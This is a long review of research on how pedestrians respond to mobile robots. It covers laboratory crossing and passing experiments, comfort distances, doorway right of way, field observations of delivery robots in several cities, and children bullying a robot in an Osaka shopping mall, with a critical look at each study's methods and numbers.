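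His timing probably wasn't perfect. He judged each participant's speed over the 3 metres before the measured area and then had another 3 metres to walk to the meeting point. If he was 5 per cent too slow, a participant crossing at right angles would have had a signed distance of about +0.11 metres. Some participants probably had leads of that size, and almost nobody used them to pass first. This is weak evidence, because a lead of 0.11 metres is much easier to give up than one of 0.6 metres, and the paper doesn't sort the crossings by who was slightly ahead.

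Another difficulty is that participants knew from the instructions that the man wouldn't react, whereas the 2017 volunteers had to discover this about the robot. A fair test would give both groups the same information.

### Virtual walkers and newer robots

In virtual reality, researchers can make a human figure as unresponsive as the 2017 robot and still vary who is ahead. In *Influence of path curvature on collision avoidance behaviour between two walkers*, 22 people avoided a virtual human who followed either a straight or a curved path. The predicted passing distance varied between trials. The crossing order rarely changed, but it changed more often when the figure approached from in front along a tight curve with a radius of 5 metres.

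This result casts some doubt on the idea that passivity alone made people give way in the 2017 experiment, because the virtual human didn't make room either and people mostly kept to the original order. Perhaps they expected a human figure to cooperate, even though it never did. They may also have been less cautious because a virtual collision can't hurt. A few participants collided with the figure, whereas everyone in the 2017 experiment avoided the robot.

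Another virtual experiment kept the obstacle passive and changed its appearance. In *Collision avoidance behavior between walkers*, sixteen people used a joystick to steer towards a target while an obstacle crossed their path at right angles. The obstacle looked like a full human body, a trunk, a pair of legs, a cylinder or a sphere. The simple shapes affected the final distance between participant and obstacle, but appearance didn't change the kind of adjustment people made. If the same is true of real robots, a robot's looks should affect how much room people leave more than they affect who goes first. Still, people using a joystick aren't walking towards anything solid, so the experiment provides little evidence about fear of injury.

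Appearance seems to matter to some extent. *The Untapped Potential of Virtual Reality in Rehabilitation of Balance and Gait*, a review, reports that people keep smaller distances from virtual humans than from virtual objects. It suggests that familiarity may be one reason, since people avoid pedestrians far more often than they avoid oncoming cylinders.

The robot's motion probably explains much of the difference between the two gymnasium experiments, because the difference is large even when the leads are similar, and people readily give way to an unresponsive person in a tie. But the results with the virtual human make it hard to claim that motion explains everything, and the 2018 volunteers still gave up more leads than pairs of people do.

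Repeating the crossing-order test with a legged or humanoid robot could help separate the effect of a robot's appearance from the effect of its motion. *How do walkers behave when crossing the way of a mobile robot* suggested trying a humanoid, but as of October 2026 no one appears to have published a replication with either kind. The paper argues that human avoidance rules depend on the position and heading of a single point moving across the floor, so a robot can follow them on wheels or legs. If people respond only to that movement, they should treat a humanoid and a wheeled robot alike.

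Some newer experiments with real robots study head-on encounters rather than who passes first. *Waist rotation angle as indicator of probable human collision-avoidance direction* examines which way people dodge when a robot comes straight towards them, and *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* includes head-on meetings in a corridor. These encounters can show which side people choose and how much space they leave, but there is no crossing point for the person or the robot to reach first.

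A direct test would have the same volunteers cross paths with a robot and with a person. The robot and the person would each sometimes keep going and sometimes make room, and the volunteers' leads would range from zero to a metre. The researchers would give the same instructions throughout and record whether behaviour changed with practice. If volunteers gave up a 0.3-metre lead as often to a person who kept going as to a robot that did, there would be little reason to think they gave way to the robot because it was a robot. Even then, the result might not hold on a pavement, because volunteers in a laboratory expect the researchers to have made the robot safe.

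## Experiments on distance, passing and shared corridors

Even when it is clear who goes first, people have to decide how much room to leave. Robot designers need to know this distance because many planners put a zone around each person that the robot tries to stay out of. Designers can take the distance from research on people only if people want the same distance from a robot as from each other.

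### How close people let a robot come

Researchers usually measure comfortable distance with the stop-distance test, in which somebody walks towards a volunteer, who says "stop" when the approach starts to feel uncomfortable. In one early experiment, the average comfortable distance between people was about 51 centimetres. That is just outside what the anthropologist Edward Hall called the intimate zone, which extends to 45 centimetres. His personal zone, for encounters at arm's length, ends at 1.2 metres.

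The distances people keep from robots are shorter than those they keep from other people in some studies and longer in others. One summary of many experiments gives average distances of 49 to 71 centimetres. Averages for the PR2, a wheeled research robot with arms, ranged from 25 to 52 centimetres. In another series of experiments, about 40 per cent of participants were comfortable with a robot inside the intimate zone. Older people in a different study stopped a small humanoid robot at 1.6 to 1.8 metres.

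These experiments used different robots, volunteers and ways of measuring. In the review *How much distance do humans keep towards robots?*, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) pooled such results statistically. They had to get some of the information by email from other researchers or estimate it from figures and text, so part of the pooled evidence is approximate.

How far people stay from a robot depends on both the person and the robot's behaviour. In *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction*, Takayama and Pantofaru (2009) found that the distance varied with the person's gender and personality and with which way the robot was facing. In an experiment with Wakamaru, a humanoid robot, researchers made the robot either likeable or dislikeable and had it either meet people's eyes or look away. Participants who disliked it kept further away when it looked at them, but its gaze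 made no difference to those who liked it. People also leave more room in front of a virtual human whose eyes follow them, so a machine's gaze seems to have some social effect.

People generally want humanlike robots to stay further away than mechanical-looking ones, though in the same line of research it made no difference whether the robot was 1.2 or 1.4 metres tall. People will walk right up to ordinary objects without discomfort, so they may treat a mechanical robot as something between an object and a person. That could explain why 40 per cent of participants let a robot into the intimate zone. The researchers suggested that these participants did not see the robot as a social being.

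Studies that only compare robots with each other can't show whether people keep less distance from a robot than from a person. One project measured personal space around a person, an avatar robot and computer-generated avatars. Its main findings were that people kept more distance in the virtual world than in the real one, and that an avatar's size affected that distance in the virtual world. Neither finding isolates the effect of being a robot. The greater distance in the virtual world also makes it less likely that people are bolder there because nothing can hurt them.

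On this evidence, there is no good reason for a general rule that gives robots a larger or smaller comfort zone than people. The differences among robots, and among the people who meet them, are larger than any consistent difference between robots and humans.

### Standing still, walking up and being passed

Someone who walks up to a robot chooses the speed and can stop at any moment, but someone who stands still while a robot approaches has to rely on it to stop, and their reaction time affects the measured distance. If the robot moves at 0.4 metres per second and halts half a second after the person first feels uncomfortable, it ends up 20 centimetres closer than they wanted. If they speak early to allow for the delay, the recorded distance may be too large.

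The robot's programming can also limit an experiment's results. In one study of a household assistant, participants were comfortable with the robot half a metre away, the closest it was programmed to come, and might have been comfortable with it closer.

The distances people keep in conversation may not apply to a robot that is only driving past. In two experiments in Eindhoven, 41 people stood still while a robot passed in front of them, behind them or to one side at 0.35 metres per second. Each person rated 24 passes for comfort on a scale of 1 to 7. Twenty people met Pepper, a humanoid 1.21 metres tall, at distances of 50, 70 and 90 centimetres. The other 21 met a custom-built automated vehicle, of the kind that carries goods in warehouses, at 60, 80 and 100 centimetres.

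Comfort rose with distance but levelled off. The researchers described this with the curve C = 1 + a(1 − exp(−d²/2σ²)), where C is comfort, d is the passing distance, a is the maximum rise in comfort and σ sets how quickly comfort rises. Comfort reaches about 39 per cent of its maximum rise at a distance of σ and about 86 per cent at 2σ. A longer detour by the robot beyond that adds very little comfort.

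The distances in these experiments are measured from the centre of the robot to the centre of the person. Pepper is 48 centimetres wide and the participants' shoulders were about 42 centimetres across, so a pass at 50 centimetres left a gap of roughly 5 centimetres. Researchers who measured from edge to edge would report that gap as the passing distance. If a planner used one measure in place of the other, the robot would either brush against people or take needlessly wide detours.

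People were least comfortable when a robot passed behind them. Pepper's average comfort rating was 5.47 for passing in front and 4.19 for passing behind, while the vehicle's ratings were 5.36 and 4.87. Some participants disliked hearing the robot and feeling the floor vibrate when they couldn't see where it was going. This fits the idea that people are uneasy when they can't tell what a robot will do.

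A robot that passes in front of someone who is walking often cuts across their path, so passing in front may not always be the better choice. The walkers in the crossing experiment with the reactive robot had already seen the robot when it passed behind them and were walking away from its path, unlike a person standing on marked footprints while a robot approaches from behind.

Walking also changes how people judge distance. Participants in earlier hallway experiments, who were walking, tended to give slightly higher comfort ratings than the people standing still in Eindhoven. Their ratings were highest when the robot also steered away from them. Walkers may have felt safer because they could avoid the robot themselves.

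The Eindhoven volunteers' only task was to judge the robot. Someone carrying shopping or reading a message might not notice a robot behind them, and might be more startled if it suddenly appeared in front. Experiments rarely vary such circumstances. Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues, in *Personal space in human-robot interaction at work*, varied room size and mental load in tests with an approaching robot because a literature review had identified context as a research gap.

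### Passing head-on in a hallway

Singamaneni and colleagues classify hallways and doorways as places for collaborative navigation, where a person and a robot have to coordinate to get through. In a hallway, each has to work out which side the other will take.

In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk back and forth along a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. The participants imagined they were factory inspectors and put coloured stickers on a pad at each end. A slim wheeled robot, the Stretch 2, always came the other way. Each person made six trips with each of five robot strategies, in an order that varied between people.

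In one strategy, the robot used movement to signal which end of the hallway it was heading for. In another, it signalled a passing side that the software had picked at random. In a third, it signalled the side that the person seemed less likely to take. In a fourth, called Social Momentum, it reinforced whichever passing side was already emerging from its own movements and the person's. In the fifth, it avoided collisions and headed for its goal without trying to signal anything.

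The signalling relies on a model of what the pedestrian believes. For each intention the robot might have, the software calculates a score C, which is lower the better the robot's movement fits that intention. The pedestrian's belief in an intention is proportional to exp(−C/λ), where a larger λ means a less attentive pedestrian. Suppose the score for passing on the right is one unit lower than the score for passing on the left. If λ is 0.5, the pedestrian is 88 per cent sure that the robot will go right. If λ is 5, they are only 55 per cent sure, and to make them 88 per cent sure the robot would have to make the difference between the scores ten times as large, which in practice means swerving earlier and more widely.

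People changed speed most abruptly when the robot signalled its destination. They moved more smoothly with all three strategies that signalled a passing side than with either of the other two. Participants complained that the destination-signalling robot ignored their location or took the path they were already on, so of the five it was the most like the passive robot in the crossing experiments.

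Participants also rated the two strategies that adapted to the person as the most competent, at 5.75 and 5.66 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.62 for the destination strategy. Signalling a random side, which could be the side the person was taking, scored 5.05, no better than not signalling.

The benefit was mainly that participants changed speed more smoothly. When asked, they did not find any strategy significantly easier to read, and the amount of unnecessary turning in their paths did not differ significantly. In a second experiment with another 45 people, signalling still helped distracted walkers move smoothly, but their ratings did not consistently reflect this.

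The first experiment did not include passing another person, so it shows that some robots are easier to walk around than others, but not how they compare with a human. The robot was also slow, normally moving at 0.33 metres per second. If a participant starts from the opposite end and walks at 1.4 metres per second, the two meet in under three and a half seconds, when the robot has moved little more than a metre. A person coming the other way would have had several times that distance to show which side they were taking.

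Robots can do better by getting out of people's way completely than by passing them neatly. In *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026), 28 people took part in an emergency evacuation experiment with several robots that yielded in four different ways, in surroundings with or without niches. Participants ranked a strategy called Hide best overall and rated it highest on six of eight questions about their experience. On the other two, efficiency and calm, the ratings depended on how well each strategy suited the surroundings. Again, the experiment compared only robot behaviours, so it doesn't show whether people would have been equally relieved to see other evacuees step aside.

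### Who goes first through a door

When a person and a robot meet at a doorway, one of them has to wait. In *Autonomy, Social Agency, and the Integration of Human and Robot Environments*, Thomas (2019) asked 20 people at Simon Fraser University in Canada to carry a form into the next room and come back, while a robot made the same trip in the opposite direction. The doorway was 97 centimetres wide. The robot's top speed was half a metre per second, and a cargo box made it 74 centimetres tall so that nobody would step over it.

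Thomas treated whoever was nearer the door as having the right of way, and arranged the starting points so that this would be the person on the way out and the robot on the way back. When a person blocked its way, the robot backed up 15 centimetres and waited. If the person came forward, it retreated and turned aside. If they didn't, it advanced after two seconds when it had the right of way and after eight seconds when it didn't.

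People almost always went first when they were nearer, but when the robot was nearer they let it through only about half the time. Five of the 20 people never gave way voluntarily and six always did. The other nine changed their behaviour in the final round, after Thomas had explained exactly how the robot worked. Four began to give way and five stopped. The five who stopped behaved as the yielding game predicts, but learning how the robot worked made almost as many people more considerate.

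Ten people gave the robot's right of way as a reason to let it go first, and five mentioned safety, including worries about damaging the robot. Five said they pressed ahead out of curiosity, and one of them also thought the test required it. These five were probing the robot, even though they had an errand to run and an experimenter was in the building.

In one round, Thomas steered the robot himself with a controller and told participants that he was doing so. If people push in front of robots because there is nobody to offend, they should have given way more often in this round, but they were no more likely to do so than when software steered the robot. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because Thomas had told participants to focus on the robot when deciding whether to pass, and with only 20 people the experiment could easily have missed a modest change.

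The experiment included no doorway encounter between two people, so participants compared the robot with a human from memory. They most often remarked that it was slower and less agile. Speed alone might account for much of their impatience. At half a metre per second, the robot took at least four seconds to cover the two metres to the door. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second could cover their own four metres in under three seconds, so they might not have thought the robot had right of way unless it set off first.

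When people respected the robot's right of way, they and the robot reached their destinations in 14.3 seconds on average, compared with 19.6 seconds when people didn't. But the robot may have gained most of the time saved, and a person in a hurry has little reason to care how long a robot takes.

Clearer signals from robots might make it easier for people to cooperate with them. *Mobile Robot Yielding Cues for Human-Robot Spatial Interaction* (2021) reports an online study with 102 people that tested cues a robot could use when giving way at a doorway. Such a study can show whether people understand a cue, but participants at a screen lose no time by waiting and risk nothing by going first.

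*Right of Way, Assertiveness and Social Recognition in Human-Robot Doorway Interaction* (Vaughan and Thomas, 2019) describes a follow-up experiment with a more assertive robot. The robot estimated early on who should go first, based on how far it and the person were from the door, rather than waiting for a deadlock. It then moved aside or pressed on to make this clear. Thomas reports that the new behaviour polarised participants, a reaction he calls "Agency Alienation". A robot that plans for the average response could then misjudge people in both groups, and it may have only a few seconds at the door to work out how a particular person will react.

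## Field studies of people passing robots

People in field studies are on their way somewhere, such as across a campus or to lunch, and the robot is only one of the things they have to get around. Some researchers have filmed them from above, which records thousands of paths but little else. Others have watched or followed working robots on foot, which shows more of what people were doing but covers far fewer people.

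### Three robots on a campus in Bonn

For the PeRoI dataset, first presented in *Pedestrians and Robots*, Agrawal, Ostermann-Myrau and colleagues (2025) filmed two outdoor sites from above for two weeks. One was a path crossing beside two office entrances, and the other was a larger open space on a university campus. In 142 hours of recordings, their software traced 18,669 paths: 15,461 with no robot there, 2,948 with a robot standing still and 260 with a robot moving.

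The study used three robots. Toyota's Human Support Robot is designed to work with people, the MPO700 is an industrial machine on wheels, and the Go1 is a four-legged robot. Only the Go1 moved, and a researcher drove it around a central spot by remote control.

| Robot | Paths | Avoided it | Approached it | Did neither | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Support Robot, stationary | 1,090 | 27.2% | 4.4% | 68.4% | 3.05 m |
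| MPO700, stationary | 837 | 34.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 3.26 m |
| Go1, stationary | 1,021 | 26.4% | 7.8% | 65.8% | 3.24 m |
| Go1, moving | 260 | 26.1% | 8.0% | 65.9% | 3.41 m |

About two thirds of people did neither. In a space 60 metres wide, most people can walk past a parked robot without changing how they walk. This result is consistent with the gymnasium experiments, because researchers there timed the robot to put it on course for a near-collision.

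The rates also depend on how the researchers sorted the responses. The 2025 version of the paper describes a simple rule. A response counts as attraction if the person is within 3 metres of the robot and heading almost straight for it. It counts as avoidance if the robot is off to one side and the person turns further away from it by more than a set angle. All other responses count as neutral.

This rule is based only on heading, so it counts people as neutral if they slow down without turning, as walkers often do to let someone else pass first. It can also wrongly count people as avoiding a robot, such as someone who turns left towards an office door while the robot happens to be on the right.

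The researchers could use the recordings without a robot to measure how often that happens. They could apply the rule to an imaginary robot in an empty spot. If 15 per cent of people turned away from the imaginary robot, only about 11 more in every hundred turned away from the real Go1. The published rates don't include this baseline.

The attraction rates may be too low. Agrawal and colleagues discarded paths that were shorter than 3.5 metres, were faster than 2.7 metres per second or contained a loop, because such paths were no use for training a model. This filter would also have removed anyone who walked in a loop around a robot to look at it. The revised paper presents it as a strength of the data that people in PeRoI kept walking steadily even when a robot was there, but the filter makes this less surprising.

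The paper counts 3,071 paths, or 16.45 per cent of the total, as influenced by a robot. That is nearly every path recorded while a robot was present, including the neutral ones. By the paper's rates, only about 1,080 people, or 5.8 per cent of the total, avoided or approached a robot.

The differences between robots are more convincing. About 80 of 1,021 people approached the stationary Go1, compared with about 13 of 837 for the MPO700, and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. People also avoided the MPO700 most often. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that people generally let mechanical-looking robots come closer than humanlike ones, although passing a robot is different from letting it approach. Where and when each robot stood may explain some of the difference.

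### The claim about the moving robot

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a moving robot repels people more strongly than a stationary one, and they build this into their prediction model. Their avoidance rates don't support that conclusion, since people turned away from the Go1 about equally often whether it moved or stood still. But with only 260 paths in the moving condition, chance could produce a difference of about 6 percentage points in either direction, so the data can't rule out that movement moderately increases or decreases avoidance.

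The conclusion is based instead on mean distance, which was 17 centimetres greater for the moving Go1. Mean distances for the three stationary robots differed by up to 21 centimetres, and the Human Support Robot had the shortest but was not the one people avoided least. Mean distance also depends on where the robot is. If a researcher parks it next to the busiest route across a square, people will pass close to it whatever they think of it. The paper does not report how much the distances varied, so readers cannot tell from it whether the 17-centimetre difference is more than chance.

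According to the paper, the moving robot attracted the highest share of people. But if the 260 people who passed it had approached at the same rate as those who passed the stationary Go1, about 20 would have done so, and the researchers recorded about 21.

A person drove the Go1 by remote control and may have steered it around people. If so, people had less reason to turn aside, and more of them might have done so if the robot had held its course.

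PeRoI also lacks a human comparison. In the condition without a robot, people crossed empty ground, with no stranger standing or wandering in the robot's place. People might well give such a stranger as much room as they gave the robots, or more.

### Small adjustments on the street

Close-up video shows that many people who seem to ignore a robot are making room for it. *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2023) draws on about 12 hours of video from three days in Milton Keynes and Northampton, and on a week of fieldwork in Tallinn. The robots belonged to the delivery company Starship. They were knee-high, had six wheels and weighed about 35 kilograms. The researchers placed some of the orders, then filmed the robot with a phone and an action camera as they followed it from the shop to the delivery point.

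Most people paid the robots little attention. Two people walking side by side moved into single file and squeezed past a lamp post as a robot came towards them. Another person, caught between a robot and a post, twisted sideways and lifted a bag out of the way. A restaurant worker setting out traffic cones pulled his trolley in three times within ten seconds and waited for the robot to pass before placing the next cone. An overhead camera would probably have missed most of this, because a person who twists and lifts a bag stays on the same path.

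People seem to have applied the rules they follow with each other, and some of the trouble came when the robot didn't respond as a person would. One window cleaner saw a robot coming, stopped work and stepped aside. A pedestrian would normally hurry through, but the robot slowed down. The cleaner told it to hurry up and gave it a little kick. Pelikan and colleagues point out that the kick, which looks like minor abuse when taken alone, came at the end of an attempt to help. The cleaner may also have been performing a little for the researcher, who was filming a few metres away.

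In another encounter, a pedestrian was walking behind a robot at the same speed when the robot braked hard at some markings on the ground. The person stopped just in time, with one arm out for balance. People can walk close behind one another because walkers rarely stop suddenly without a visible reason, but nothing visible from the street explained the robot's stop. The researchers had many similar moments while following the robots.

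People could accommodate the robots without liking them, and Pelikan and colleagues warn against treating accommodation as acceptance. The observations also don't show that people treat robots differently from other people. Pedestrians fall into single file for a pram or a courier with a trolley too, and nobody filmed couriers on the same streets for comparison.

*Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) describes field tests in which many people deliberately ignored a robotic trash can, secretly controlled by a person, when they didn't want it to come over. In a Japanese shopping mall, roughly half of passers-by ignored a humanoid unless it spoke and asked them not to. That is lower than the two thirds in Bonn, but the two figures measure different things, since a person can stare at a robot without changing course or step around it without looking at it.

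### Who gives way in Seoul

For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours over two weeks in two districts of Seoul where delivery robots had been running for at least 18 months. They walked beside the robots, interviewed staff at 15 businesses and spoke to more than 30 people who shared the street with them, such as couriers, cleaners and people handing out leaflets. They saw people routinely give way to the robots, which they call "robot privilege".

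*Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, by the same two researchers, reports that the robots rarely moved aside for anyone. The robots sounded a car horn or played a recorded request to let them pass, but only when a person was in the way. They stayed silent for banners, parcels, dogs and other delivery robots.

This looks like the opposite of what Millard-Ball's argument predicts, since these pedestrians had more than a year to learn whether the robots would stop. But in the same study, the robots often stopped and honked on crowded pavements at lunchtime. In the yielding game, a robot that stops has yielded, even if the person then steps aside to be polite or to end the noise. An observer walking beside the robot sees people clear a path for it, while someone in the lunchtime crowd may notice only that it stopped. To settle who gives way, researchers would have to count who slowed or turned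 first, as they did in the gymnasium.

People in both districts gave way to the robots but didn't leave the usual space around them as they did around each other. They also touched the robots and fiddled with their antennas. This is one of the few observations that compare robots and people in the same place. It suggests that people cleared a path for the robots out of habit, as they would for anything that needs to get through, but didn't grant them the personal space that makes it rude to touch a stranger. However, a restaurant employee who was tired of dealing with people all day preferred the robots to human couriers.

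Cheon and Shin found that employees partly controlled the robots. The employees followed them in ordinary clothes and face masks, adjusted their speed and routes with controllers, and hid when customers came to collect their food. People were therefore sometimes responding to human driving, which matters if engineers use these encounters to predict how people will treat a robot driven only by its software.

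### Close encounters on shared paths

In *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, Gehrke, Russo and colleagues (2022) measured risk without waiting for an accident by timing how closely people and robots missed each other at Northern Arizona University. They used post-encroachment time, which is the interval between one traveller leaving a spot and the other reaching it, so a value of zero is a collision. They also recorded whether anybody swerved or stopped.

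According to Weinberg and colleagues' summary of the results, pedestrians and cyclists changed course to avoid the robots, and many encounters were close enough to suggest a high chance of collision, a problem that was slightly worse for cyclists. But post-encroachment time was developed for traffic, and the same value does not indicate the same risk at walking speed. In one second, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres, while a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.5 metres. People routinely pass each other with gaps that small and can still stop if they have misjudged them. Cyclists have less room for error because they are moving fast even when the robot is slow.

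In Pittsburgh, by contrast, Weinberg and colleagues saw no collisions or near-collisions in 25 hours of watching delivery robots. They attributed this to quiet pavements and to the robots stopping and waiting when anyone came too close. Twenty-five hours is also a short time. If near-collisions happened once every eight hours on average, observers would still have about a one in twenty chance of seeing none.

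### People who cannot easily step aside

When a robot stops and waits, the other person has to find a way past, which is easy for most people but may be harder for people with motor disabilities. Han, Li and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people with such disabilities for *The Robot in Our Path*. The participants already deal with poor ramps and inconsiderate pedestrians, and they doubted that the robots could accommodate them as well as people on foot. They described how they would have to adapt, so the interviews are evidence of what they expect rather than of what happens.

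There is little direct observation to compare with it. In Pittsburgh, Weinberg and colleagues rarely saw anyone with a mobility aid near a robot. One woman in a wheelchair met a robot on a crosswalk, and she and her carer stopped halfway across to watch it. She rated the robots 5 out of 5 for safety because they stopped for anything in their way and waited until it had gone. The encounter seems to have been brief, but she was already confident that a robot would yield to her.

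Girma (2020), a disability rights advocate who walks with a guide dog, tested a Starship robot by standing in front of it. It stopped about 30 centimetres from the dog's nose. She hoped it would recognise a pedestrian and move away, but it stayed where it was, which led to a standoff. The same behaviour reassured the woman in the wheelchair.

A stationary robot leaves plenty of room to pass on a wide crosswalk, but at a dropped kerb it can block the only route for people who can't step off the kerb. A delivery robot blocked a dropped kerb during an earlier pilot in Pittsburgh. A robot trained on recordings of able-bodied walkers might not detect the problem, since almost everyone in those recordings can step off a kerb.

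Dogs can make it difficult for their owners to pass a robot. One woman in Pittsburgh stopped to photograph a robot, and her two dogs began to bark and lunge at it. She moved into the road to get them past, a cyclist swerved around her, and two people behind her slowed down. A model based only on the distance between the woman and the robot would leave out the dogs, the cyclist and the people behind her.

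### Helping a stuck robot

Some people help robots as well as making room for them. In Britain, Pelikan and colleagues filmed a pedestrian who stopped to press the crossing button for a waiting robot. In Pittsburgh, Weinberg and colleagues made 16 visits, observing from café tables or while walking along the pavement. They did not follow the robots, so that nobody would connect them with the machines. Their field notes describe several occasions when people rescued a robot.

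A woman found a 15-kilogram robot with a wheel caught at the edge of the pavement. She examined it for about a minute, spoke to it, lifted it out, patted it and walked on smiling. Other passersby, including a man with a dog who took a picture of one, left stuck robots where they were.

Late in the pilot, the robots began to sound a siren and display the words "HELP ME" when they were in trouble. A woman talking on her phone went straight to one, pushed it free with her foot and photographed it when its screen changed to a thank-you message. Weinberg and colleagues thought that people were readier to help after the change. But they also reported that a siren was in use at the start of the pilot, and that people might take it as a warning to stay away. The written message may have made people readier to help, or they may have helped more because they had seen the robots before.

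In an experiment that Weinberg and colleagues cite, a hidden operator controlled a stuck robot, and passers-by were more likely to help if it asked aloud and kept trying to move. Movement shows that the robot has a goal it can't reach, which makes it easier to see what kind of help it needs.

People who help a robot don't always approve of it. Observers in Estonia spent four days watching people around delivery robots in heavy snow. Some social media comments complained that people who freed the robots were giving free labour to a delivery company.

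A construction worker in Pittsburgh helped a robot get past a vacuum tube that lay across its path. He stopped in the middle of the pavement and watched the robot come towards him, so at first he seemed to be blocking its way. When the robot was within about half a metre of the tube, he lifted the tube and let the robot roll underneath. Robots are sometimes programmed to turn around to escape people who block them. If this one had done so, it would have abandoned a route that was about to open.

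### Touching and testing

Pelikan and colleagues filmed a pedestrian who pulled a robot's antenna while walking past. In Pittsburgh, most of the people who tested the robots were children. Children were also more likely than adults to stop for a long time. A mother and her four children gathered around a robot for more than a minute after it halted in front of them. One child asked why it had stopped, another reached out to touch it, and the mother said not to touch it because it wasn't theirs.

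Two boys on the same streets pushed a stationary robot about 60 centimetres, then ran to a second one and put their hands on it. They asked whether it could hear and see them. The robot stopped whenever somebody stood in front of it, so the boys could examine it for as long as they liked. An employee of the operator eventually came over and spoke to the family. Researchers noticed this kind of probing with much earlier robots too. *Walking with Robots* cites a report of children who discovered that they could play with a robot's sensors.

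Adults in Pittsburgh talked about testing the robots more often than they tested them. A house painter jokingly offered a colleague 30 dollars to urinate on one. The colleague replied that the robots probably had cameras and somebody would know if they touched it. A robot can't take offence, but the thought that someone is watching through its cameras may partly restrain people instead. The observers saw very little hostility, but the city's records of the pilot include kicks and vandalism, so some incidents happened when the observers weren't there.

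### Whether the responses fade

To find out whether a response is a novelty effect, researchers would have to record the same people on their first encounter with a robot and again after many more. None of these field studies did so, and they provide little evidence about habituation.

Many of the same students and office workers probably crossed the two sites every day for two weeks, but PeRoI can't identify anyone who came back, because the software gave people a new number each time they entered the picture. The dataset could still show whether avoidance on the tenth day differed from avoidance on the first, but Agrawal and colleagues publish only one rate for each robot.

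For their fieldwork in Seoul, Cheon and Shin chose districts where the robots had been running for a long time, so that novelty would matter less. In the busy central district, almost nobody stopped to look. The robots didn't bother people who spent their working days on the street. Casual observers called the robots cute, while people who lived or worked alongside the robots found them admirable.

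Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because people still stopped to watch in the other district, where the robots had also been running for more than a year. The streets there were quieter. In the centre, many people were in a hurry, and the fast-moving crowd left little opportunity to stop.

The same group of office workers treated a robot differently within an hour. Going to lunch, they complained that it was in the way. Coming back, some patted it and remarked that it was there again. A researcher who observed them before lunch in the first month and after lunch in the twelfth would have seen what looked like growing affection.

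Comparing cities is no more reliable a way to tell whether curiosity about robots fades. The robots in Pittsburgh were new, and people photographed them, discussed what they might be carrying and asked who owned them. In Milton Keynes and Northampton, people mostly treated the robots as unremarkable. This difference would be consistent with fading curiosity, but it could also come from differences in the towns, the robots and the methods. Pelikan and colleagues were also looking for small adjustments that other studies overlook.

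Helping might fade too. According to *Walking with Robots*, the rescues from the snow in Tallinn happened early in the service. People may be less willing to dig out the twentieth robot than the first, especially if they start to see it as unpaid work. They may also get better at it, or come to see it as a routine part of winter. The four days of observation can't show which of these will happen.

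People can lose their curiosity about robots and still give way to them. In Seoul, people who no longer found the robots interesting still stepped aside. This fits the suggestion that people learn from how robots behave, because these robots seldom went around anyone and kept asking until the way was clear. It doesn't show whether people would keep stepping aside for a quieter robot that simply waited. New people also keep arriving on a street, so some passers-by will always be unused to the robots. After more than a year of deliveries, children walking home from school still waved at them.

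## Children who obstructed and hit a robot in a shopping mall

Most of the children in the street studies touched a robot, questioned it or waved at it, and then moved on. In a shopping mall in Osaka, researchers from ATR, a Japanese research institute, and several universities saw some children block a robot for minutes at a time, insult it and sometimes kick or punch it. The researchers counted and timed the encounters, so their results give some idea of when curiosity about a robot turns into abuse.

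### From blocking to violence

The robot was a Robovie 2, a wheeled humanoid with a head and two arms, which an operator steered around the mall by remote control. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, the robot politely asked anyone blocking its path to step aside. If they didn't move, it went in the opposite direction. A child could therefore make the robot stop, speak and turn around just by standing still, and the robot did nothing unpleasant in return.

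Many children persistently obstructed the robot, but fewer became hostile. According to the researchers' summary, quoted in Improbable Research's *Little Kids versus (slightly bigger) Robots* (2015), only some said bad things to it, and they kicked or punched it "at times". One child called the robot an idiot eight times. Others shook it, and a couple of times a child hit its head with a bottle.

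The researchers counted some nonviolent behavior as robot abuse, so their figures for abuse cover more than kicks and punches. For example, if a child keeps blocking the robot after it has asked several times to pass, that can count as abuse even if nobody has touched it.

The team observed the robot for two hours in each of two areas of the mall. They coded 185 interactions and judged 19 of them to be abuse, about one in ten, or one every 13 minutes. This count excludes everyone who walked past without stopping, so the share of all passing children who abused the robot must have been smaller. The project's Japanese journal paper, *Robot Navigation Strategy for Escaping from Children's Bullying*, reports 117 persistent attacks in total, so the behaviour was not limited to one afternoon. Still, Kanda, one of the researchers in the mall, writes in *Moral interaction for social robots* (2023)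 that most users have received such robots well.

### Which encounters turned into abuse

The abusive encounters lasted longer than the others and involved more children. Parents were also less likely to be there.

| | Abuse (19 encounters) | No abuse (166 encounters) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 238 s | 40 s |
| Average number of other children | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Parents present | 21% | 55% |

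From these percentages, parents were present in about 4 of the abusive encounters and about 91 of the others. Abuse therefore occurred in roughly 4 per cent of encounters with a parent present and 17 per cent of those without. Parents may have restrained their children, but children who wander around a mall without their parents are probably also older and bolder. Four cases of abuse with a parent present are too few to separate these explanations.

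The researchers built a logistic model from the length of the encounter and the number of other children. This kind of model adds up the risk factors and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(0.5935n + 0.003218t − 3.084)))

Here p is the probability of abuse, n is the number of other children and t is the time in seconds. With three other children after 30 seconds, the sum is 1.78 + 0.097 − 3.084 = −1.207, which gives a probability of 0.23. With one other child after 200 seconds, the probability is 0.136. The number of other children matters far more than time in this model, since each additional child adds as much to the sum as another 184 seconds.

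The researchers' example doesn't quite match their formula. They give a probability of abuse of 0.048 for one other child at 30 seconds, but the formula gives 0.084 and produces 0.048 only if n is zero. They may have counted the children differently from how they defined n. For an average harmless encounter, with 2.1 other children and 40 seconds, the formula gives about 15 per cent, although only 10 per cent of all encounters were abusive. With n one lower, it gives 9 per cent. The formula is probably more reliable for comparing situations than for predicting how often abuse will happen.

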